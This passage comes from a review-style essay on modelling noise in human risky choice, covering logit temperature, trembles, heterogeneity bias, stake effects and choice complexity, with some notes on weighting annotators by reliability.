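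Wilcox identified the same flaw and proposed fixing it with contextual utility, which divides by the utility range to cancel the flattening. Wilcox proves that with this change, if two gambles have the same average and use the same three prizes, greater risk aversion always makes the chooser more likely to pick the safer one for a given β.

Fitting a separate β to each person is not always enough. Wilcox did this for 53 people who had each made 500 choices between gambles with prizes from £0 to £150. The fitted β rose steeply with the fitted r, just enough to compensate for the flattening over those prizes. But the same relationship would not compensate for the flattening over prizes of £100, £150 and £200. So a person's β from an additive model may partly describe the shape of their utility curve, and it can't safely be applied to a new range of stakes.

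### Holt and Laury's lottery menu

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) studied whether people become more risk-averse when more money is at stake, and they had to deal with noise to answer that question. Each subject made ten decisions between a safe option, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky option, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. Both options had a 10% chance of the higher prize in the first decision, and the chance rose by ten points with each decision until it reached 100%. On average, the safe option was worth $1.17 more in the first decision, while the risky one was worth $0.18 more in the fifth and $1.85 more in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would choose the safe option four times and then switch to the risky one. The experimenters paid out one of the ten decisions, chosen at random.

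The 212 subjects, mostly students and some business school faculty, first completed the menu for these prizes. They then faced prizes 20, 50 or 90 times as large, in most cases first hypothetically and then for real cash. They had to give up their first-round winnings to play for the large cash prizes, and nobody declined.

| Stakes | Safe prizes | Risky prizes | Subjects playing for cash | Safe choices, hypothetical | Safe choices, cash |
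|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | $2.00 or $1.60 | $3.85 or $0.10 | 212 | – | 5.2 |
| 20× | $40 or $32 | $77 or $2 | 150 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50× | $100 or $80 | $192.50 or $5 | 19 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90× | $180 or $144 | $346.50 or $9 | 18 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

*Average number of safe choices out of ten.*

Raising the stakes changed subjects' choices a lot when the prizes were paid in cash, but hardly at all when they were hypothetical. At 90 times the original prizes, six of the 18 subjects chose the safe option in every decision except the last, where the higher prize was certain. When the prizes went back to their small size at the end, subjects chose almost as they had at the start.

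These averages could still have a duller explanation. Not everyone switched cleanly from safe to risky: 28 subjects went back to the safe option at least once in the first menu. If larger prizes made people more careful, a mild preference for the safe option would show up more consistently, and safe choices could become more common in some decisions without any change in taste. Holt and Laury therefore fitted taste and noise together. They used Luce's ratio rule, with a noise parameter μ equal to 1/β, and a utility function with two parameters, a and r:

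U(x) = (1 − exp(−a · x^(1−r))) / a

When r and a are both positive, risk aversion rises as all prizes grow in proportion. The maximum-likelihood estimates were μ = 0.134, r = 0.269 and a = 0.029, with a standard error of 0.0046 on μ.

A μ of 0.134 means β ≈ 7.5. An option with 10% more expected utility then has odds of 1.1^7.5, or about 2 to 1, so people choose it 67% of the time. With a 50% advantage, they choose it 95% of the time. These percentages are easier to compare across studies than μ, because this β applies to the logarithm of utility rather than to dollars.

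The fitted model shows that greater care at higher stakes cannot by itself explain the rise in safe choices. In the fifth decision, the predicted chance of a safe choice is 65% at the original prizes, 79% at 20 times and 92% at 90 times. Less noise could have produced that rise. But in the seventh decision, most people preferred the risky option at the original prizes, so less noise would have made safe choices rarer. The predicted chance of a safe choice instead rises from 20% to 36% and then 64%. In the raw data, too, the share of subjects who made at least seven safe choices rose from 17% with small prizes to 39% at 20 times. Tastes must have changed, or at least the utility curve must bend in a way that makes large gambles less attractive. Because Holt and Laury used one noise parameter, μ, for all stakes, their estimate does not show whether noise changed as well.

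When they left out subjects who had switched back from risky to safe, μ fell to 0.110, and the 67% became 70%. The drop in μ is surprisingly small, since everyone who remained had made choices that an error-free person could have made. A fixed taste for risk produces a single switch. But these subjects switched at different points, and the model assumed that they all had the same tastes. Much of μ is probably due to differences in taste between people, so 0.110 should not be read as the noise in any one person's choices.

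The last decision happens to test the error model, because the safe option pays a certain $2.00 and the risky one a certain $3.85. With the fitted parameters, the ratio rule predicts that about 3% of people, or six of the 212 subjects, would choose the $2.00, but none did. The only two people who ever took the smaller certain sum were choosing between hypothetical prizes. Bhatia and Loomes describe this problem, in which the model predicts more dominated choices than people make.

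Glenn Harrison and colleagues objected that subjects had always faced the large cash prizes after the small ones, which could have exaggerated the effect. Holt and Laury responded in a 2005 paper, also called *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, with new subjects who each saw only one menu. The average number of safe choices rose from 5.7 to 6.7 when cash prizes were multiplied by 20, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 when hypothetical prizes were. The effect of larger cash prizes therefore does not depend on the order.

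### Which model fits people best

In *Which Error Story is Best?*, Carbone and Hey (1999) compared the two assumptions from 1994 on the same data. They took Orme and Hey's 80 subjects, who had answered 100 questions on each of two occasions, and fitted nine theories of risky choice to each person, once with a constant chance of error and once with additive error. Under a constant chance of error, the size of the gap in value between the options doesn't affect how likely a mistake is, so the best-fitting tastes are those that mispredict the fewest choices. The constant chance did somewhat better overall, but people differed sharply. For some, all nine constant-error versions beat all nine additive ones, while for others the order was nearly reversed. Carbone and Hey conclude that looking for one best model for everybody would be seriously misleading. However, they did not fit a combination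 of the two, and either model might fit better for someone who makes both kinds of error. Wilcox cites later work that found significant trembles on top of additive error in the same data.

In a harder test with these subjects, Wilcox fitted each model to choices from two sets of prizes and used it to predict choices from a third. People chose the safer gamble 76% of the time in the sets used for fitting, but only 38% of the time in the third. Contextual utility predicted best, significantly ahead of additive error, random preferences and the ratio rule. On the data used for fitting, its lead over additive error and random preferences was too small to be convincing, and the ratio rule was clearly worst. Wilcox also compared expected utility with a more flexible theory in which people can overweight or underweight probabilities. Switching from expected utility to the flexible theory, with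 contextual utility as the error model, improved the log-likelihood of the predictions by 21. Switching from additive error to contextual utility, with the flexible theory, improved it by 113. The error model therefore mattered more for prediction than the theory of taste, although economists have put far more effort into theories of taste.

Drichoutis and Lusk (2012), in *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making Under Risk*, also found that contextual utility improved the fit. They gave Holt and Laury's menu to 100 students in Greece, with prizes in euros and at five times that level. Depending on the combination of taste and error models, the average student's estimated r ranged from −0.63 (strongly risk-seeking) to 0.69 (strongly risk-averse). Some of this variation has little to do with errors. Under expected utility alone, r stayed between about 0.6 and 0.7. The extreme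 estimates came from more flexible models, including one that let some choices follow expected utility and others the probability-weighting theory. In that model, the estimated share of choices following expected utility was 14% with one additive error formula and 85% with another. The two formulas are close to the normal and logit curves, which barely differ, so the data probably could not determine the share.

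Drichoutis and Lusk excluded 16 of the 100 students for failing the check in the last row of the menu, where the risky option is certain to pay more. This is common and often sensible, but those are the mistakes that would reveal a tremble. A noise estimate that excludes these students applies to a more attentive group than the one that supplied the data.

Using the wrong error model can also bias the estimate of what people want. Bhatia and Loomes simulated people whose tastes fluctuated and who also made response errors. One simulated person was typically slightly risk-averse, yet chose a 50% chance of $10 over a sure $5 in 53% of cases. Symmetric fluctuations in taste had asymmetric effects on utility, because differences in utility grow faster as tastes move towards risk-seeking. When Bhatia and Loomes fitted a model with response errors only, risk-neutral people appeared risk-averse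 and strongly risk-averse people appeared less risk-averse than they were, a bias that more data would not have removed.

When the reward gaps are known, the easiest safeguard is to collect choices over a wide range of them, including some pairs that nobody should get wrong. Fitting the model to some gaps and predicting the error rate at others repeats Wilcox's test on a small scale. When the gaps depend on an unknown utility curve, the researcher has to estimate that curve at the same time. Chen and Liu show how to do this without choosing its formula in advance. They require only that the curve rises, that it never gets steeper as the sums grow, and that its slope has an upper limit. Maximum likelihood then becomes a convex problem, so a search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one. But the method still assumes additive Gumbel errors of constant size, so trembles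 would lower its estimate of β.

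## How much noise varies between people

Many participants in the experiments described so far were students, and Carbone and Hey found that even students differed in the kind of errors they made. To measure noise in a broader population, von Gaudecker, van Soest and Wengström (2009), in *Heterogeneity in Risky Choice Behaviour in a Broad Population*, gave lottery menus to 1,422 members of an internet survey panel that matches the Dutch population on observable characteristics. The panel's organisers lend equipment to households without a computer, so it includes people who would otherwise be offline.

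Each screen offered four choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. On one screen, the safer lottery paid €21 or €18, while the riskier one paid €54 or lost €9. The chance of the higher outcome was the same for both lotteries and rose from 25% in the first choice to 100% in the fourth. People who answered a screen consistently then saw a second one with smaller steps in probability. There were seven sets of prizes, so each person made between 28 and 56 choices. About a third of the participants made hypothetical choices. The rest had a one-in-ten chance that the experimenters would play out one of their choices for real money, and slightly more than half of this group played for prizes a third as large.

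People made plain mistakes in about 35% of the prize sets, either switching back and forth or picking an option that was certain to be worse. They chose a dominated option on about 12% of the screens where they could, according to the online appendix to the version that von Gaudecker and colleagues published in the American Economic Review in 2011. By contrast, none of the 212 subjects took the smaller certain sum in Holt and Laury's menu with small cash prizes.

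In the model, each person has their own risk aversion, loss aversion, preference for learning the outcome early or late, and tremble. When people don't tremble, they follow the logit model, based on the difference in the options' certainty equivalents in euros. For the larger prizes, the estimated temperature T is about 4.1 euros, so β is about 0.24 per euro, and the median tremble is 8.3%. With these values, a person picks an option worth €10 more to them about 88% of the time, and one worth €1 more only about 55% of the time. For the smaller prizes, T was much lower, at about 1.2 euros.

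The 2011 appendix reports similar estimates, with T again about 4.1 euros and a median tremble of 7.6% to 8.8%, depending on the specification and the group the model is fitted to.

However, the median is a poor guide to individuals. About 21% of people have a tremble above 0.34. At 0.34, a person picks the better option only 78% of the time when it is worth €10 more, and at most 83% of the time no matter how much more it is worth. The 21% comes from a smooth distribution fitted to the whole sample, so it depends partly on the distribution's assumed shape.

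### Age, education, wealth and time taken

Von Gaudecker and colleagues also estimated how the tremble varies with people's characteristics. The baseline in the table is a man aged 18 to 34 with the lowest level of education, a low income and little wealth, who took between 9 and 18 minutes.

| | 2009 paper | Appendix to the 2011 version |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline median tremble | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Aged 45–54 | +4.8 | +5.1 |
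| Aged 55–64 | +14.1 | +13.6 |
| Aged 65 or over | +29.3 | +25.9 |
| University education | −6.2 | −5.7 |
| Household wealth above €200,000 | −3.2 | −3.3 |
| Took less than 9 minutes | +8.2 | +6.1 |
| Took more than 18 minutes | −4.9 | −3.3 |

*Change in the median tremble, in percentage points, when one characteristic differs from the baseline. The appendix column is from a specification that lets people's tastes and trembles be correlated.*

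Age has the largest effect. A man over 65 who otherwise matches the baseline has a median tremble of about 40%. The changes in the table can't be added together, because the model applies them on a logit scale. In the 2009 estimates, a man over 65 who has a university education but otherwise matches the baseline has a median tremble of about 19%. Income and self-rated financial knowledge had no significant effect.

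The time people took is harder to interpret. Rushing may cause errors, but people who don't care about the task may both rush and choose carelessly. The sample leaves out 138 people who finished faster than anyone in a parallel laboratory experiment, so the full panel was probably noisier than these estimates suggest.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave the same panel a different task and also found that younger, better-educated and higher-income people chose more consistently. A one-standard-deviation rise in the consistency score was associated with 15–19% more wealth. These findings make it less likely that the Dutch results merely reflect confusion about lottery menus, although both experiments drew on the same panel.

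Even large differences between groups can be poor predictors of how noisy an individual is. Adding all the demographic variables and the time taken to the 2009 model reduces the unexplained variance in the tremble by only about 14% on the logit scale. From these characteristics alone, the model would predict a tremble above 0.34 for 1% of people, whereas an estimated 21% have a tremble that high.

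A person's own choices reveal much more about how noisy they are than their age or education does. One woman made such consistent choices that her tremble was below 7% with 95% probability. Another's choices followed no clear pattern, and her tremble was probably close to 1. A developer who wants to weight annotators by reliability should therefore look first at their past choices.

The parallel laboratory experiment, with 178 students at Tilburg University, shows that a convenience sample can understate the tremble. The median student had a tremble of about 0.5%, and 88% were below 10%, compared with just over half of the panel. Young, highly educated people in the panel had error rates close to the students', so the gap seems to come from who took part rather than from the panel doing the experiment online. The temperature was almost the same in both samples, at 4.2 and 4.1 euros.

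### Why everyone has the same temperature

That similarity is between averages. Within each sample, von Gaudecker and colleagues held T equal across people and let only the tremble vary. They explain that the data could in theory identify personal differences in both, but these were difficult to estimate separately.

The table below shows why by comparing a person who has the usual β and a tremble of 0.34 with someone who never trembles but has about half that β.

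| Advantage of the better option | Tremble 0.34, β = 0.24 per euro | No tremble, β = 0.125 per euro |
|---|---|---|
| €1 | 54% | 53% |
| €5 | 68% | 65% |
| €10 | 78% | 78% |
| €33 | 83% | 98% |

*Probability of picking the better option.*

The two people behave almost identically until the advantage becomes very large. The last row of the menu has such an advantage, since a certain €54 is €33 better than a certain €21. But the seven opening screens contain only one such row each, and a person with the median tremble would get about 0.3 of the seven wrong. Seven rows per person are enough to estimate an average tremble over 1,422 people, but not to tell whether a particular person trembles or has a low β.

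The Dutch estimates therefore show that people differ greatly in how often they err, but they don't show that everyone has the same β. Some of the variation in the tremble probably reflects differences in β. The personal trembles may therefore be unreliable for predicting errors at large reward gaps, where differences in tremble and differences in β imply different error rates.

### When noise looks like a difference in taste

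An analyst who assumes that everyone is equally noisy can mistake differences in noise for differences in taste. Suppose a menu has ten rows and a risk-neutral person should choose the safer option in only the first two. Someone with the same tastes who chooses at random 40% of the time will make 3.2 safe choices on average, because entirely random choices would average five. An analyst who counts safe choices would conclude that this person is risk-averse.

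A different menu can reverse the error. If a risk-averse person would make seven safe choices without noise, the same tremble lowers the average to 6.2, so noise looks like a taste for risk. Any characteristic correlated with noise, such as age or cognitive ability, can then seem correlated with risk aversion on one menu and with risk-seeking on the other.

Economists tested this on 1,396 Danish adults, who completed two menus about a year apart and took a 20-question intelligence test based on visual patterns. A risk-neutral person should switch early on one menu and halfway down the other. When the economists fitted a model in which noise did not depend on personal characteristics, people with higher scores appeared less risk-averse. When they let both the tremble and the random variation in taste depend on the score and other characteristics, higher scores went with less noise, and the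 relationship between the score and risk aversion was no longer significant.

Combining the two menus made the design more balanced, because noise biases their estimates in opposite directions for moderately risk-averse people. This reduced the false relationship but did not remove it. A perfectly balanced menu would have to be centred on each person's true switching point, which is what the researcher is trying to estimate. The economists therefore recommend combining varied menus with a model in which noise depends on the same characteristics as taste.

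In the Danish data, age and education were more closely related to noise than to risk aversion, whereas several personality traits remained related to risk aversion. But noise does not explain every group difference. When Von Gaudecker and colleagues allowed the tremble to vary with age, they still found that people over 65 were more risk-averse.

### Fitting one β to a mixed group

Many researchers pool everyone's choices and fit a single β. *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality* (Golman, 2011) proves that when people with different values of β choose between two options with a known reward gap, the fitted value is always below their average β.

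The proof uses the shape of the logit curve. For a positive gap, accuracy rises with β at a decreasing rate, so the group's average accuracy is lower than the accuracy of one person with the average β. Since the fitted β has to match the group's accuracy, it must be lower than the average β.

Suppose half of a group has β = 1 and the other half has β = 3, for an average of 2.

| Reward gap | Accuracy at β = 1 | Accuracy at β = 3 | Group accuracy | Fitted single β |
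|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% | 72% | 1.89 |
| 1 | 73% | 95% | 84% | 1.67 |
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% | 94% | 1.37 |
| 4 | 98.2% | over 99.9% | 99.1% | 1.18 |

The bias disappears as the gap approaches zero and grows as the gap widens. On easy choices, nearly all the mistakes come from the noisier half, so the fitted β approaches the lowest value in the group, which is 1 here. Golman proves that this limit holds for any mixture of logit choosers. The downward bias also occurs with normally distributed errors and any other single-peaked error distribution.

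A mixed group can also look as though it trembles. A researcher who fits β = 1.67 to choices at a gap of 1 would expect about one error in 800 at a gap of 4, but the group in this example makes about one in 110, even though nobody in it trembles. Before adding a tremble to a pooled model, it is worth checking whether the errors on easy choices come from a few people.

Golman illustrates the problem with an old experiment in which 214 people played a simple game. One move always paid one unit more than the other, and people chose it 90% of the time, which gives a β of 2.20 if everyone shares the same β. But the same result could come from two equal groups with β = 1.52 and β = 3.85, which average 2.68, or from one group with β ≈ 1.39 and another that almost never errs. In the second case, dividing all the payoffs by 100 could raise the fitted β to about 108, even though nobody's own β had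 changed.

Golman simulated 8,013 combinations of games and individual β values to see how large the bias might be when there can be more than two options. The fitted β was below the true average in 93% of them, and was 85% of it on average. The exceptions arose partly because payoffs in these games depend on what other people do. The 85% depends on the values chosen for the simulations, so it would be a mistake to correct a fitted β by dividing it by 0.85.

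This bias does little harm if the researcher only wants to predict the same group's choices at the same gap, since the fitted β reproduces the group's accuracy there. It causes errors when the researcher applies the fitted β to other gaps or treats it as a typical person's β.

### Can a model separate noise from strength of preference?

Giving each person their own β seems to be the obvious solution. Economists who study consumer choice often do this without knowing the reward gaps, by estimating tastes and noise together. Many of them use a mixed logit model, in which the weights that people put on a product's attributes vary across the population, usually following a normal distribution. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, added differences in β to this. In their model, person n's weights are

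β_n · w + [γ + (1 − γ) · β_n] · η_n

where w is the average person's weights, η_n is how person n's tastes differ from the average, and β_n has a mean of 1. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets whether β_n also multiplies the personal differences in taste. At γ = 0 it multiplies them fully, and at γ = 1 it leaves them alone. If β_n is 1 for everyone, the model becomes an ordinary mixed logit. If η_n is zero for everyone, people differ only in scale, so someone with β_n = 0.5 has exactly half the average weight on every attribute.

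Fiebig and colleagues fitted the models to ten surveys about medical procedures, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. On two standard measures of fit that penalise extra parameters, a model with differences in β beat the mixed logit in all ten surveys. The full model did best in seven and the scale-only model in three. Allowing for differences in β helped describe both people who seemed to choose almost at random and people who almost always decided by a single attribute. These differences accounted for a larger share of the improvement in fit in the medical and phone surveys, and Fiebig and colleagues tentatively suggest that scale matters more when the options are complex.

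The medical result has another explanation. Someone very worried about an illness may put twice as much weight on a test's accuracy, cost and waiting time. This person's choices would look exactly like those of someone with half those weights and twice the β. Fiebig and colleagues acknowledge this equivalence.

Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that this makes trying to separate the two misguided. A larger β scales up all of a person's weights together, so differences in β between people appear in the data as correlation between the weights. A mixed logit that allows correlated weights therefore already includes differences in β. They argue that the generalised model fits better because multiplying the weights by β_n produces more flexible distributions, with skew and long tails that a normal distribution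 lacks. If tastes themselves had such a distribution, the generalised model could fit better even if everyone were equally noisy.

Hess and Train (2017) show in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models* that the generalised model is a restricted form of mixed logit. In its typical form, it allows for correlation from differences in scale but not from other sources. They conclude that the many published claims to have estimated scale heterogeneity separately are incorrect.

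Nobody can identify the absolute level of β from these data, but Feit (2009), in *Extending the Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, had already defended the claim that choices can reveal one person's β relative to another's if the options have several attributes. When people differ in β, the weights on attributes that matter a lot on average become skewed and strongly correlated, which helps to reveal the differences. In a survey about personal computers, Feit found that older people chose less reliably and self-described experts more reliably. Feit also found that the method needs more people, and more choices from each person, than commercial market research usually collects.

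Feit's argument works only if β varies independently of taste, as the model assumes. People who call themselves computer experts may simply care more about every feature of a computer, which would produce the same skew and correlation. So the objection seems right, and a better fit alone is not evidence that people differ in noise. The generalised model is still useful for predicting choices.

Separating noise from strength of preference requires evidence from outside the choices. Hess and Rose accept that this may be possible if researchers also measure something related to β. For example, Hess and Stathopoulos (2013), in *Linking response quality to survey engagement*, combine the choice model with a measure of how engaged people were with the survey. This assumes that engagement affects only how reliably people choose, but people who care more about the subject may also be more engaged.

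The Dutch lottery experiment provided firmer evidence because some of its options were worse for anyone who prefers more money to less. Weak preferences can explain why someone wavers between two similar gambles, but they can't easily explain why someone would choose a guaranteed €21 over a guaranteed €54.

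## How noise changes with stakes, difficulty and experience

A β measured at small stakes may not predict choices at larger ones. Suppose someone picks the better of two options 80% of the time, and every payoff is then multiplied by four. If β stays the same, the logit choice model raises the odds of a correct choice to the fourth power, from 4 to 1 to 256 to 1, and the error rate falls from 20% to 0.4%. But in the Dutch lottery experiment, the fitted temperature was more than three times as high when the prizes were three times as large, so the noise grew roughly in proportion to the money.

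### Larger payoffs in games

Games allow a cleaner test because the standard prediction, Nash equilibrium, does not depend on the size of the payoffs. Each player's strategy is a best reply to the others', and multiplying all payoffs by four leaves every best reply unchanged. In a quantal response equilibrium, players instead follow a noisy rule such as the logit choice model. The reward gaps between a player's options depend on how the other players behave, and those players are noisy too, so the equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities that are consistent with one another.

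For example, suppose one player chooses Up or Down while the other chooses Left or Right. The first player earns 9 if the choices are Up and Left, 1 if they are Down and Right, and nothing otherwise. The second player earns 1 in the two cases where the first earns nothing.

| | First player chooses Up | Second player chooses Left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, any payoff scale | 50% | 10% |
| Logit equilibrium, β = 1 | 89% | 31% |
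| Logit equilibrium, β = 1, payoffs multiplied by four | 74% | 13% |

*Predicted play in the example game.*

*The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior* (McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey, 1999) reports experiments on asymmetric games in which each player has two moves and the only Nash equilibrium requires both to randomise. The experiments gave little support for the changes in behaviour that the logit equilibrium predicts when payoffs grow. The model fitted significantly better when β could differ between players.

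Such differences can hide the effect of stakes even if nobody's β changes, as in Golman's mixed groups. If half of the players have β = 3 and the other half are nearly guessing, with β = 0.05, the group errs 27% of the time at a reward gap of 1 and still 23% at a gap of 4.

Experience can also change β. When McKelvey and Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995, they fitted it to data from older experiments and found that β tended to rise as players gained experience. Part of the rise may come from players learning what their opponents do. If an analyst assumes that players predict their opponents correctly, a beginner who predicts wrongly will look noisy even when choosing carefully. Annotators who are still learning the guidelines could look noisy for the same reason, so a β fitted to their first few dozen labels may be too low for their later work.

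### Noise in the sense of magnitude

Errors would also respond less to stakes if people judged amounts of money roughly as they judge brightness or the number of dots on a screen. To tell which of two clouds has more dots with a given accuracy, people need a difference proportional to the number of dots. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) apply this idea to choices between a sure sum C and a probability p of winning a larger sum X.

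Theirs is the model that Woodford describes, in which people correct for imprecise impressions by leaning towards typical amounts. Each impression is a random draw from a normal distribution centred on the amount's logarithm, with standard deviation ν. The amounts that the person expects have a standard deviation of σ on the same scale, and after the correction only a share s = σ²/(σ² + ν²) of any difference in impressions survives. The person then picks the option with the higher estimated average payoff. This gives

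P(gamble) = Φ([log(X/C) − log(1/p)/s] / (√2 · ν))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The amounts enter only through the ratio X/C, so multiplying both by four has no effect.

The table compares this with a logit model in expected money. The parameters, β = 0.4 per dollar, ν = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, make the two models agree in the first row.

| Sure sum | 50% chance of | Gamble's advantage on average | Logit model | Noisy magnitudes |
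|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $12 | $1 | 60% | 60% |
| $20 | $48 | $4 | 83% | 60% |
| $20 | $42 | $1 | 60% | 41% |

*Predicted probability of choosing the gamble.*

In the third row, the gap is still $1 but is a smaller share of the amounts involved. The noisy-magnitude model then predicts that people will usually choose the sure sum, because with these parameters a gamble has to be worth about 12% more than the sure sum before people choose it half the time. To reproduce the 60% in the second row, the logit model would need β = 0.1 per dollar, a quarter of its original value.

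Khaw and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 Columbia University students, who each made several hundred choices. The sure sum took six values from $5.55 to $31.40, and the gamble offered a 58% chance of winning between one and four times that sum. They avoided round numbers to discourage mental arithmetic, and repeated each choice several times in random order. When they plotted the share of risky choices against the ratio of the gamble's prize to the sure sum (X/C), the curves for the six sure sums nearly coincided, although the one for $31.40 was somewhat flatter.

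They also compared their model with a logit model in which each person's utility curve could bend. Both models had two parameters per person. The data favoured the noisy-magnitude model by a factor of more than 10²⁶, and it also predicted choices held back from the fitting better, though by a smaller margin. Two later studies with similar designs found that choices depended mainly on the ratio of the amounts.

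The overlapping curves alone don't show where the noise arises, because Luce's ratio rule, which Holt and Laury used, also depends only on X/C if utility is a power of the amount. The stronger evidence for noisy magnitudes is Khaw and colleagues' finding that subjects who chose more randomly also tended to be more averse to small risks. A replication linked both tendencies to a separate measure of how imprecisely people judge numbers. In the noisy-magnitude model, a larger ν makes choices more erratic and raises the premium that people require for taking the gamble. In the ratio rule, noise and taste are separate parameters, so a link between randomness and risk aversion would be a coincidence.

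In another experiment they cite, narrowing the range of payoffs across trials made choices between lotteries less random. A person's β for a given pair may therefore depend on the other pairs in the batch.

People judge some amounts more precisely than this. Khaw and colleagues don't expect anyone to choose a guaranteed $20 over a guaranteed $22, because people can compare the two by counting. The ratio also doesn't explain everything at higher stakes, since Holt and Laury's subjects became more cautious when playing for hundreds of dollars in cash.

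How people are asked to respond also matters. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022), 28 subjects stated how much they would pay for a lottery instead of choosing between it and a sure sum. As the prize grew, their bids fell relative to the lottery's average payoff. Khaw and colleagues can explain this with the same logarithmic noise, because someone who names a price has to judge a range of possible bids, not just one sum the experimenter proposes. A noise level estimated from pairwise comparisons may therefore be wrong for ratings, even when the same people judge the same items.

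### A month's income for a correct answer

The stakes in most of these experiments were small, so people may simply not have tried hard enough. To test this, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (*Cognitive Biases*) offered 1,236 university students in Nairobi a bonus for correct answers to well-known reasoning problems. The bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30) for about half of the students. For the rest it was 100 times as large, more than the median student's monthly income.

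| Problem | Correct, standard bonus | Correct, 100× bonus | Average time, standard bonus | Average time, 100× bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 38% | 48% | 157 s | 213 s |
| Base rates, abstract wording | 11% | 8% | 303 s | 445 s |
| Base rates, intuitive wording | 25% | 33% | 369 s | 560 s |
| Card selection, abstract wording | 19% | 14% | 175 s | 227 s |
| Card selection, intuitive wording | 59% | 62% | 106 s | 135 s |

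*Accuracy and response time per question at two levels of reward.*

The cognitive reflection questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 shillings, not 10. In the base-rate problems, students estimate how likely someone is to have a disease after a positive test, and in the card problems, they choose which cards could show that a rule is false. Only the improvement on the reflection questions was statistically significant. In another task, students' estimates of unfamiliar quantities moved towards an arbitrary number about as much with the large bonus as with the small one.

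The large bonus did make people work harder. Response times rose by 39% overall, but an extra minute on a problem went with only about one percentage point more accuracy. For the abstract problems, Enke and colleagues can rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 points. For the intuitive base-rate problem, they cannot rule out a gain as large as 18 points, so incentives may help there.

A logit model with β fixed per shilling fits these results badly, because it predicts that a hundredfold increase in the gap would eliminate nearly all errors. Letting β vary with the stakes would not fix the model either. Across all bonus levels, about half the answers to the reflection questions were the tempting wrong one and only 39% were correct, a bias that no positive β can reproduce. Enke and colleagues suggest that solving many of these problems depends more on finding the right way to look at them than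 on effort. Paying annotators more may reduce careless mistakes, but it probably won't help much when an annotator doesn't know how to check a proof.

### How hard the options are to compare

The logit model measures difficulty only by how close the options are in value. But some pairs are hard to compare even when one option is much better. Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, set out to measure this kind of difficulty. They showed people 2,220 sets of lotteries and offered $10 for identifying the lottery with the highest average payout, so that differences in taste would not count as mistakes. The average error rate was 27%. They then looked for features of the lotteries that predicted the errors.

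The best predictor was a measure called excess dissimilarity. It is the area between the two lotteries' cumulative probability curves, minus the difference in their average payouts. It is zero when one lottery is at least as good as the other at every point on the curves, and large when each lottery has big advantages over the other.

For example, an 80% chance of $20 is worth $16 on average. A 70% chance of $21 and a 21% chance of $70 are both worth $14.70, or $1.30 less. The first lottery's excess dissimilarity is 1.4 with the second and 21 with the third. In the fitted index, this difference alone makes the predicted error rate about 12 percentage points higher for the choice between the first and third lotteries. Larger payouts, more possible outcomes and the chance of a loss also made errors more common.

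Enke and Shubatt next used the index to predict nearly a million choices in 10,923 pairs of lotteries, where people could follow their own tastes. Between the simplest and the most complex pairs, the share of people who chose inconsistently over five repetitions rose by 35 percentage points, and the share who chose the lottery with the higher average payout fell by 39 points. Complexity explained 30% of the variation in inconsistency between pairs, while the estimated gap in subjective value explained only 3%.

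Two of their examples show what this means for β. In one, people chose between a sure $25 and a lottery that paid $18 with 99% probability and $33 otherwise. In the other, they chose between a sure $26 and a lottery that paid $8 with 75% probability and $52 otherwise. In both, the sure sum was about $7 more than the lottery's average payout, but 9% of people chose the lottery in the first case and 42% in the second. If people care only about the average payout, β is about 0.34 per dollar for the first pair and 0.05 for the second, a sevenfold difference. Some people who chose the second lottery may have liked the chance of winning $52, so the true difference in β could be smaller. Enke and Shubatt picked these examples for illustration, and most pairs would differ less.

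When Enke and Shubatt let β depend on complexity, a model in which people care only about average payouts explained 60% of the variation in choice rates, up from 46% with a constant β. A model that kept β constant but added curved utility, loss aversion and distorted probabilities explained 58%. This richer model still predicted too many errors on simple pairs and too few on complex ones.

Ignoring complexity also biases estimates of taste. Enke and Shubatt fitted a utility function of the form x^a, where a below 1 means risk aversion. They estimated a = 0.77 from problems where the lottery was worth more than the sure sum, and 1.04 from problems where it was worth less. As with the unbalanced lottery menus, noise looked like a difference in taste because it pushed choices towards 50-50 in both sets.

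Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that complexity matters. In *Complexity and Satisficing*, Salant and Spenkuch (2024) study hundreds of millions of decisions in chess, where options vary widely in complexity. In their model, complexity makes people misjudge how good an option is, and people settle for one that seems good enough without looking for the best. The chess data fit this model's predictions and contradict those of models in which players maximise. If annotators also stop at the first acceptable answer, a better estimate of β would not fully solve the problem, because the logit model assumes that they compare both answers and pick the one that seems better.

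### One person across several tasks

Even if β changes from task to task, some people might still choose less noisily than others in every task. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein and colleagues (2022) gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session. In the first, participants learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, from feedback that was right 70% of the time. In the second, they looked for a coin in one of two boxes, and the better box changed without warning. In the third, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture, with reliable feedback but up to five pictures to remember at once.

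The researchers fitted a learning model to each task, with parameters for how quickly people learned and how noisily they chose. The values of the noise parameters differed significantly between every pair of tasks. But people who were noisy in one task tended to be noisy in the others, and noise changed with age in similar ways across tasks. The agreement was still significantly weaker than estimation error alone would explain. Learning rates did not carry over between tasks at all.

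Some of the mismatch may come from differences between the models used for each task. The third task's model included working memory and its own noise parameter. Such differences would also be a problem in practice, because researchers usually choose a model to suit the task.

### When people randomise on purpose

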